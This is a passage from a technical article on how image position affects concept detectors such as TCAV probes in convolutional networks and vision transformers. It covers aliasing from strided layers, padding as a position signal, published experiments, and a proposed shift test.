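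In photographs, they found classes, including anemone fish, for which the "edges" and "middle" versions of a concept scored on opposite sides of the random baseline. Photographers tend to put fish in the middle, so some of this difference may reflect the images rather than the network. Left and right vectors also scored differently in a vision transformer they fine-tuned on Elements, but the difference was much smaller than in ResNet-50. They describe the transformer results as preliminary.

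TCAV scores can also be unstable for a reason unrelated to position. A score counts only the sign of each image's sensitivity, and if the true sensitivity is zero, the sign depends only on random variation in the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the score may then not shrink, no matter how many random images each run uses. Averaging the scores of several independent runs reduces the variance. A difference in score between one left-biased and one right-biased vector is therefore weak evidence, and Nicolson and colleagues were right to train 30 of each.

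Sharing weights seems to make the scores more consistent between types of probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With position-specific weights, every type of probe gave dog breeds raised scores of about 0.7, but the scores differed between probe types by a roughly constant offset. With shared weights, the offset disappeared, unrelated classes scored closer to 0.5, and related animals such as primates stood out less.

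### Concepts that include a place

Position is sometimes part of a concept's meaning. In an extended version of their work, Nicolson and colleagues examined a network that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or benign. The instrument's circular opening leaves dark corners in some pictures, and a network might learn to associate them with one of the diagnoses. A dark patch in the middle, however, could be the lesion itself. A shared 1 × 1 kernel can distinguish dark corners from a dark patch in the middle only if the receptive field includes enough of the surroundings or if padding has added information about the border to the activations.

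The position-specific vectors for "dark corners" had their highest norms in the corners in earlier layers, as expected, but those for "dark borders" had high norms only at the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the training images had too many dark borders on that side, so they trained again on images flipped at random in both directions. Accuracy improved, but the norms became only slightly more even. They infer that the network represents dark borders differently on different sides. A shared detector could not have shown such a difference. An accidental imbalance in the flipped images could also have contributed.

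The same pictures also show the danger of position-specific weights. The vectors for medical features, such as irregular streaks, had their highest norms in the centre because lesions in the dataset must be centred. This position comes from how the pictures were taken and is unrelated to the meaning of "irregular streaks", so the detector could fail on a picture with the lesion to one side. Shared weights are better for detecting the rulers in some of the pictures, because a ruler can lie anywhere.

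Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a similar problem with buildings. Their position-specific classifier probes often relied on a feature in the upper corners of the image, perhaps because it indicated sky and therefore an outdoor scene. Shared probes did this much less often, and the researchers attribute the remaining cases to position signals from padding.

### Ways to give a detector position

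If position is part of the concept, a flattened probe can learn any arrangement, including all four corners at once. But it needs positive examples for every relevant position, and it can't distinguish positions that are part of the concept from those where the concept happened to appear in the training images.

An alternative with fewer weights than position-specific kernels keeps the shared kernel and adds two coordinate channels, which contain each position's column and row. This adds only two weights to the kernel. Let $x$ run from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and let the score be $e - 2 - 4x$, where the evidence $e$ is 4 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. The concept scores 2 at the left edge, 0 in the middle and −2 at the right edge, while empty positions never score above −2. A cut-off just above zero on the maximum score therefore detects the concept only in the left half.

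In effect, the coordinates give each position its own bias while the weights for the concept stay the same everywhere. This has three consequences:

- Strong evidence can override the preference for a place. With $e = 7$, the concept is detected even at the right edge, where it scores 1.
- Two coordinates can only tilt the score map in one direction. To favour all four corners, the detector needs another channel, such as the distance from the centre, or a separate bias for each of the 49 positions.
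- Coordinates have no effect if the detector averages its scores. Their contribution is then the same for every image, and the ordinary bias can absorb it.

For detectors that average, the weights themselves have to vary with position. One compromise is $w_{c,i,j} = \alpha_c + \beta_c x_j + \gamma_c y_i$, where $y_i$ is the row coordinate. It takes 6,144 weights on the ResNet-50 map instead of 100,352. The resulting $w_{c,i,j}$ can be higher on the left than on the right, or at the top than at the bottom, but not higher at all four corners than at the centre.

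The remaining option is to detect the concept with shared weights and state the spatial condition afterwards, as Rabold and colleagues did with their rules about noses and mouths. "Dark corners" becomes a detector for dark patches and a requirement that the patch lie in a corner. People can read this condition and change it without retraining. A relation such as "above" also still holds when the whole face moves, whereas a weight tied to a grid position no longer lines up with the same part of the face. However, the detector has to locate the concept reliably, and someone has to know the right condition in advance. When the condition is known, this is usually the best choice, because the detector learns the concept's appearance from every position and the condition specifies where the concept must be.

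However, a probe with shared weights can't reveal an unsuspected dependence of the network on image position. A position-specific probe can, as the dark borders suggest, but it mixes this dependence with any positional bias in the probe's training images. Wang and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Concept Contribution Spatially*, offer a way to separate the two. They train a classifier on the activations of single positions, use it to find where stripes appear in an image, and use the gradients to estimate how much the stripes contribute to the output "zebra". With a shared concept vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, the sensitivity at each position is $\mathbf{g}_{i,j}\cdot\boldsymbol{\alpha}$. Since $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ is the same everywhere, any variation across the map must come from the gradients. If the images show the concept equally often at every position, a consistent difference between positions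 suggests that the network itself treats them differently.

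## Testing whether the network beneath shifts with its input

If moving a wheel by one pixel in a photograph changes the activations around it, even a shared kernel gives the wheel a different score. These changes have three main causes: pooling and strided layers skip positions, padding marks the edges of the image, and training can make a network depend on where objects usually appear.

### Skipped positions

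*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) demonstrates the effect of skipping with a row of eight numbers. Max pooling with a width and stride of 2 keeps the larger value of each pair, so it turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and a zero enters on the right, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first output.

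Max pooling with a stride of 2 takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, and then discards every second result. Taking the maximum is equivariant, but discarding results isn't, because a shift by one place changes which ones are kept. A shift by two places moves the output by one, so equivariance still holds for multiples of the stride. Each further layer with a stride of 2 doubles the smallest shift that preserves equivariance. Zhang confirmed this in a VGG network for 32-pixel images by comparing shifted activation maps with the maps of shifted images. They agreed perfectly up to the first pooling layer, but after it only for shifts by multiples of 2, then of 4, and so on.

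A layer with a cumulative stride of $j$ therefore guarantees exact equivariance for only one in $j^2$ two-dimensional shifts. That is one in 256 for VGG16's last convolutional layer and one in 1,024 for the last stage of ResNet-50.

The effect of the other shifts depends on how sharply a channel responds. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) applies the sampling theorem from signal processing. If the activations vary slowly enough across the image, the skipped values can be reconstructed from those that remain, and the sum over the remaining positions is the same for every shift. A channel that responds only when an eye lies exactly at the centre of its receptive field violates this condition. With a stride of 2, it is active only when the eye is at an even pixel.

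The guarantee covers sums and means but not the maximum, which many concept detectors use. Even for a smooth peak, the maximum over the grid is lower when the top of the peak falls between two grid positions.

### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they moved the crop of each photograph by one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, pasted it onto a black 224-pixel canvas and moved it by one pixel. The table shows the share of images for which the network's top answer changed. ResNet-50 appears twice because two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, supply differently trained versions.

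| Network | Crop moved | Pasted image moved |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

The networks did worse on the pasted images largely because these looked unlike the training data. When the pasted photograph nearly filled the canvas, the answer changed about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer networks at the smallest size. Even among ordinary crops, the networks were much more stable on photographs that resembled training images. Training on random crops had evidently made their answers stable under small shifts only for pictures like those in the training data.

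Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same answer for two random shifts of the same image. ResNet-50 reached 89.2%, so its answers differed for about one pair in nine.

### Blurring and its limits

Zhang's remedy is to blur the values just before discarding some of them. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and a row that wraps around at the ends, the two outputs in the example become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Their sums change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 3, while their maxima change from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0.75. In this example, then, blurring makes the means equal but the maxima unequal. Blurring does make the maximum more stable when a peak is so narrow that subsampling would otherwise either keep it or miss it completely. For a single 1 in a row of zeros, the maximum after subsampling is either 1 or 0 without blurring, and either 0.5 or 0.25 with it.

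The table shows the effect of a slightly wider blur on networks trained with ImageNet.

| Network | Consistency | With blur | Accuracy | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.8% | 90.4% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

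Blurring does not reduce accuracy, but most of the inconsistency remains. When Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on small pasted images, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers. They attribute this to the non-linear steps between layers. For example, blurring a single 1 with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the 1 was. Both sum to 8, but a threshold of 5 removes everything from the first and leaves the 6 in the second. A concept detector with a cut-off of 5 would likewise find the concept in one image and miss it in the other.

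Removing all subsampling solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on 32-pixel images, and it was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as an ordinary one. For large images, this would take too much computation.

### Designs for exact consistency

Later designs subsample differently. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), introduced in 2021, computes every subsampled version and keeps the one with the largest norm. In Zhang's example, the two versions are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and APS keeps the second wherever the row starts. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) instead removes the frequencies that the coarser grid can't represent, and proves that the layer is then equivariant in the signal-processing sense. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) adds that normalisation layers, which rescale activations,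 can also create frequencies too high for the grid, so fixing the pooling layers may not be enough.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares APS with a design that avoids such frequencies throughout the network. The tests used XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet. The last column gives the accuracy when an adversary chooses the worst whole-pixel shift for each image.

| Version | Accuracy | Same answer after whole-pixel shift | Same answer after half-pixel shift | Accuracy at worst shift |
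|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% |
| With APS | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% |

APS is exact for whole-pixel shifts because it chooses among whole-pixel grids, but a real camera doesn't move in whole pixels. The alias-free version is slightly less exact for whole-pixel shifts and handles half-pixel shifts almost as well. All these shifts were cyclic, with pixels that left on one side returning on the other, so no new content entered at the edges.

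### How zeros at the edge become coordinates

Padding gives a network information about position even without subsampling. Take a row of seven ones and a kernel with the weights 1, 1, 1. With a zero added at each end, the output is 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second layer of the same kind gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. The input was uniform, but the output varies with distance from the edge. The effect spreads inwards by one position per layer, and after several strided layers one position corresponds to many pixels.

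Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, describe another mechanism, which works even on an empty background. A kernel can copy each value one place to the left, so the response to an object at the left edge falls outside the map and the maximum is 0, while an object at the right edge gives a maximum of 1. They trained a network with a single 5 × 5 kernel, zero padding and global max pooling to tell whether an image patch was at the top left or the bottom right. It succeeded every time, although a translation-invariant network could only guess.

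Adding wider and wider black borders around the images tested how far from the edge networks can encode position. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two places when the border was 128 pixels wide. No pixel in a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the position signal can reach the whole image. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, with their convolutional weights frozen, encoded position further from the edge than networks with random weights.

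Another experiment tested whether a network would use vertical position when the task didn't require it. Each image showed a red and a green block, and the class depended only on which was further left. In training, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

| Treatment of the edges | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
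|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With zero padding, the network learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. Leaving out the padding didn't fix this, because the kernel then can't apply all its weights to an object at the edge. Full convolution adds enough zeros that every weight is applied to every pixel. In a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it raised consistency from 90.2% to 91.4%, and to 92.8% when combined with Zhang's blur.

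Full convolution prevents responses from being cut off at the edge of the map, but a detector that reads single positions can still tell where the border is, because the row of seven ones becomes 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. This may explain why another group, discussed next, found that more padding made position easier to read.

### Reading position from a frozen network

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, built something close to a concept detector for "place". They froze a pretrained classifier and trained one convolutional layer on its activations to predict how far to the right each position was, regardless of what the image showed. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true positions on photographs.

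| Source of the activations | Kernel | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 3 × 3 | 0.01 |
| VGG16 | 1 × 1 | 0.54 |
| VGG16 | 3 × 3 | 0.74 |
| VGG16, padding removed | 3 × 3 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 3 × 3 | 0.93 |

These readouts combined activations from five depths. With one depth at a time, the correlation for VGG16 rose from 0.10 in the first block to 0.66 in the last. On plain white images, the correlation reached 0.87 for VGG16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152, so the signal must come from the network rather than the images. The fall from 0.74 to 0.38 when padding was removed suggests that padding is a major source of the signal. However, removing padding from a network trained with it also disturbs its other activations, which may explain part of the fall.

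Adding zeros around the readout's own input raised the correlation for the bare image from 0.01 to 0.27, and a border twice as wide raised it to 0.40. The follow-up *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) equates the wider border with full convolution and reports that zero padding encodes more information about absolute position than the other common kinds of padding.

The result for the 1 × 1 kernel implies that shared weights alone may not ensure translation invariance. If some combination of channels grows steadily from bottom to top, weights on those channels have the same effect as an added coordinate channel. A shared detector for "sky", trained only on photographs with the sky at the top, could therefore learn to respond partly to height. If the training images show the concept in varied places, responding to height no longer improves the detector's fit.

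Averaging over the feature map doesn't remove position information either. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that networks encode position in the pattern of active channels, which survives when each channel is reduced to one number. According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialise in detecting padding.

### A blind spot for traffic lights

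In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues traced a traffic-light detector's failure to padding. The detector found a small, clearly visible light in one video frame but missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly. Like a concept kernel, the part of the detector responsible for small objects applies the same weights at every position of an inner layer, which here has 512 channels on a 45 × 80 grid.

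Alsallakh and colleagues found the cause by giving the network an all-black image. The average activation maps should have been uniform, but they contained bands parallel to the edges, which grew stronger and moved inwards from layer to layer. One band, near the top of the image, raised the scores for "background" and lowered those for "traffic light". In a real scene, a traffic light inside this band scored 7%, and moving the picture up or down restored a high score. The researchers then plotted the score for a single light placed at many positions, which showed the blind spot directly.

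Padding with mirrored activation values instead of zeros removed the blind spot without any retraining, leaving only a periodic variation. Retraining with mirror padding raised average precision, a standard measure for object detectors, from 49.6% to 57.0% when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least half.

Uneven padding makes the problem worse. When a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2 crosses a 224-pixel image with one zero added on each side, its last window ends at pixel 225 of 226, so it never uses the zeros on the right or, likewise, at the bottom. In ResNets this occurs at all five downsampling layers, and training adapts the kernels to zeros that appear only at the top and left. An input of 225 pixels avoids this, and retraining at that size improved the accuracy of five classifiers by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. VGG networks downsample without padding and show little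 of this asymmetry.

### Invariance that a network learns and loses

A network can also learn to respond the same way to an object in different places. To separate this learning from the effect of the architecture, Biscione and Bowers trained seven networks on small images placed at the left edge of a black canvas, then tested them on the same images across the rest of the canvas. Of the networks that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 was accurate at the new locations for most of the five datasets, and even it did better after pretraining. Biscione and Bowers suggest that it may benefit from each layer's access to the outputs of earlier layers. The two modified VGG networks, one with Zhang's blur and one with full convolution, did only slightly better than the standard version.

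ResNet-50 also failed, although it averages each channel over the feature map before classifying. Its accuracy varied in a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, as one would expect if the layers below give matching activations only for certain shifts. A VGG16 with the same kind of averaging reached 98% accuracy.

Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy at new locations for every network. Pretraining on simple images of digits or clothes also helped if they appeared all over the canvas. When each letter of the alphabet stayed within its own ninth of the canvas during training, the network recognised it only there, even though the letters together covered the whole canvas.

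Biscione and Bowers also compared activations in the second-to-last layer, which is closer to what a concept detector uses. If $T$ is the average cosine similarity between an object and a moved copy of it, and $U$ the average similarity between different objects, their measure is

$$I = \frac{T-U}{1-U}.$$

The measure is 1 if moving an object leaves the network's activations unchanged, and 0 if moving it changes them as much as replacing it with another object. Without subtracting $U$, a network that gives nearly the same activations for every image would seem invariant. The measure was below 0.2 for almost all untrained networks. After the networks were trained on images placed all over the canvas, it averaged 0.83 on datasets they had never processed.

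Further training could undo a network's ability to recognise objects wherever they appear. Networks that recognised rendered 3D objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy were then trained on the same objects at one location, and their average accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%. Training a concept detector can't cause this loss, because the network stays frozen. But if someone fine-tunes the network on, say, centred product photographs, earlier shift tests no longer apply.

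An earlier study of handwritten digits, *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018), found that training data affected translation invariance more than architecture did. The networks had one or two convolutional layers and up to two pooling layers, and were trained on 50,000 images of either centred or randomly moved digits. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on moved digits, was less sensitive to shifts than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. But all these networks ended in fully connected layers with separate weights for each position, so much of what they learned from the moved digits may lie in those weights, which a concept detector on a convolutional layer never uses.

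### From whole classifiers to an inner layer

Most of these experiments measured a classifier's final answer, which also depends on the layers above the one a concept detector uses. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues replaced VGG-16's fully connected layers with global average pooling and retrained only the final layer. On 160 ImageNet classes, the average relative loss in performance under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05, which suggests that a little under half of the loss came from the upper layers. The remaining loss, which would also affect a concept detector, had a periodic pattern that they trace to the pooling layers.

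Downsampling and padding affect a detector only through the layers below it, so a detector on an early layer should be less affected than one on a late layer. Azulay and Weiss tested this by training classifiers on the inner layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers from early layers, and the share rose with depth. But a detector for concepts such as faces needs a deep layer to have enough context.

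The percentages for classifiers don't carry over to concept detectors. A classifier's answer can flip because two classes were almost tied, while a concept score well above its cut-off can stay above it after the same change. But a detector that takes the maximum depends on a single position, so it can be more sensitive to local changes than a classifier that averages 49 positions.

Measurements on newer convolutional designs are scarce. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) again compares VGG and ResNet models, and finds that VGG is more consistent under shifts than ResNets of similar accuracy, though blurring closes the gap. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still names the causes that Azulay and Weiss identified, so the problem isn't confined to the networks of 2018.

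A 1 × 1 concept detector also works on a vision transformer, where it reads the features of one image patch at a time. The same test is necessary there. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a shift by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. It also adds a position code to each patch, so even a shift by exactly 16 pixels can change the features. The original XCiT-Nano's consistency of 83.7% shows that this sensitivity can affect the final answer, but it doesn't measure the patch features themselves.

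### A shift test for one detector

The most reliable way to test whether a detector's score depends on position is to move the concept and measure how the score changes. The procedure below combines the score-by-position map of Alsallakh and colleagues with the distinction between shifts smaller than a stride and shifts by whole strides.

1. Calculate the cumulative stride $j$ of the chosen layer.
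2. Run the network on an empty background and record the score map. Bands or bright corners in this map come from padding.
3. Paste a cut-out of the concept near the middle and move it one pixel at a time through a full stride, first sideways and then vertically. Record the highest score and its place on the map.
4. Move the cut-out across the image in steps of $j$ pixels, keeping all of it inside the frame, and record the same two values.
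5. Repeat this with other examples of the concept, with other backgrounds, and with objects that don't show the concept.

Any sideways shift can be written as $t = jq + r$, where $q$ counts whole strides and the remainder $r$ runs from 0 to $j-1$. Let $P(q,r)$ be the highest score after that shift, with $q=0$ near the middle of the image. Two differences separate the causes:

$$\text{wobble} = \max_r P(0,r) - \min_r P(0,r), \qquad \text{drift}(q) = P(q,0) - P(0,0).$$

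Wobble comes mainly from downsampling, because the cut-out moves too little for the change in its distance from the edge to matter much. Moving the cut-out by whole strides keeps it in the same place relative to the sampling grid, so drift comes from padding.

To illustrate the calculation, this invented example uses a layer with a stride of 8, a 224-pixel image, a concept 32 pixels wide and a cut-off of 2.5.

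| Shift (px) | Whole strides | Remainder (px) | Highest score | Column of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 10 and 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 64 | 8 | 0 | 4.0 | 18 |
| 112 | 14 | 0 | 3.7 | 24 |
| 128 | 16 | 0 | 2.9 | 26 |
| 132 | 16 | 4 | 1.7 | 26 and 27 |

The wobble is 4.0 − 2.8 = 1.2, and the drift after 16 strides is −1.1. Neither alone takes the score below the threshold, but together they make the detector miss the concept at 132 pixels. The peak moves by one column for every 8 pixels, as it should. If it stayed in place while the cut-out moved, the detector would be responding to something other than the cut-out.

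In deep layers, padding may affect even the middle of the image. The receptive field in VGG16's last convolutional layer is 196 pixels wide, so in a 224-pixel image it avoids the edges only at positions within 14 pixels of the centre. Convolutional layers accept larger inputs, and a 448-pixel canvas increases this margin to 126 pixels. Repeating the one-pixel steps on the larger canvas gives a cleaner measure of the wobble. The drift can be tested by temporarily switching to mirror padding, as Alsallakh and colleagues did. If the drift disappears, the zero padding caused it.

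The background also affects the test. Even a black canvas usually stops being zero after the first layer, because the network adds constants to its activations, so the padding differs from the background in later layers. A cut-out on a plain canvas also looks unlike a photograph, and Azulay and Weiss's results suggest that this exaggerates the wobble. Moving a crop within a larger photograph is more realistic, but new content enters at one side. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues avoid black borders by tiling copies of the image and moving the frame across them, but this can split an object between opposite edges, and the network's own padding remains.

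Whether to correct a large wobble or drift depends on the detector's purpose. If the detector is meant to explain the network, a blind spot may be a real property that engineers need to know about. For a detector that only has to find the concept, running the network on several shifted copies of the image and keeping the highest score reduces the wobble. With a stride of 8, four copies shifted by 0 or 4 pixels in each direction halve the largest sideways distance to a grid position, from 4 pixels to 2. In the example, this raises the lowest score near the middle from 2.8 to 3.4. The cut-off then needs to be reset, because taking the maximum over four copies also raises the scores of images without the concept.
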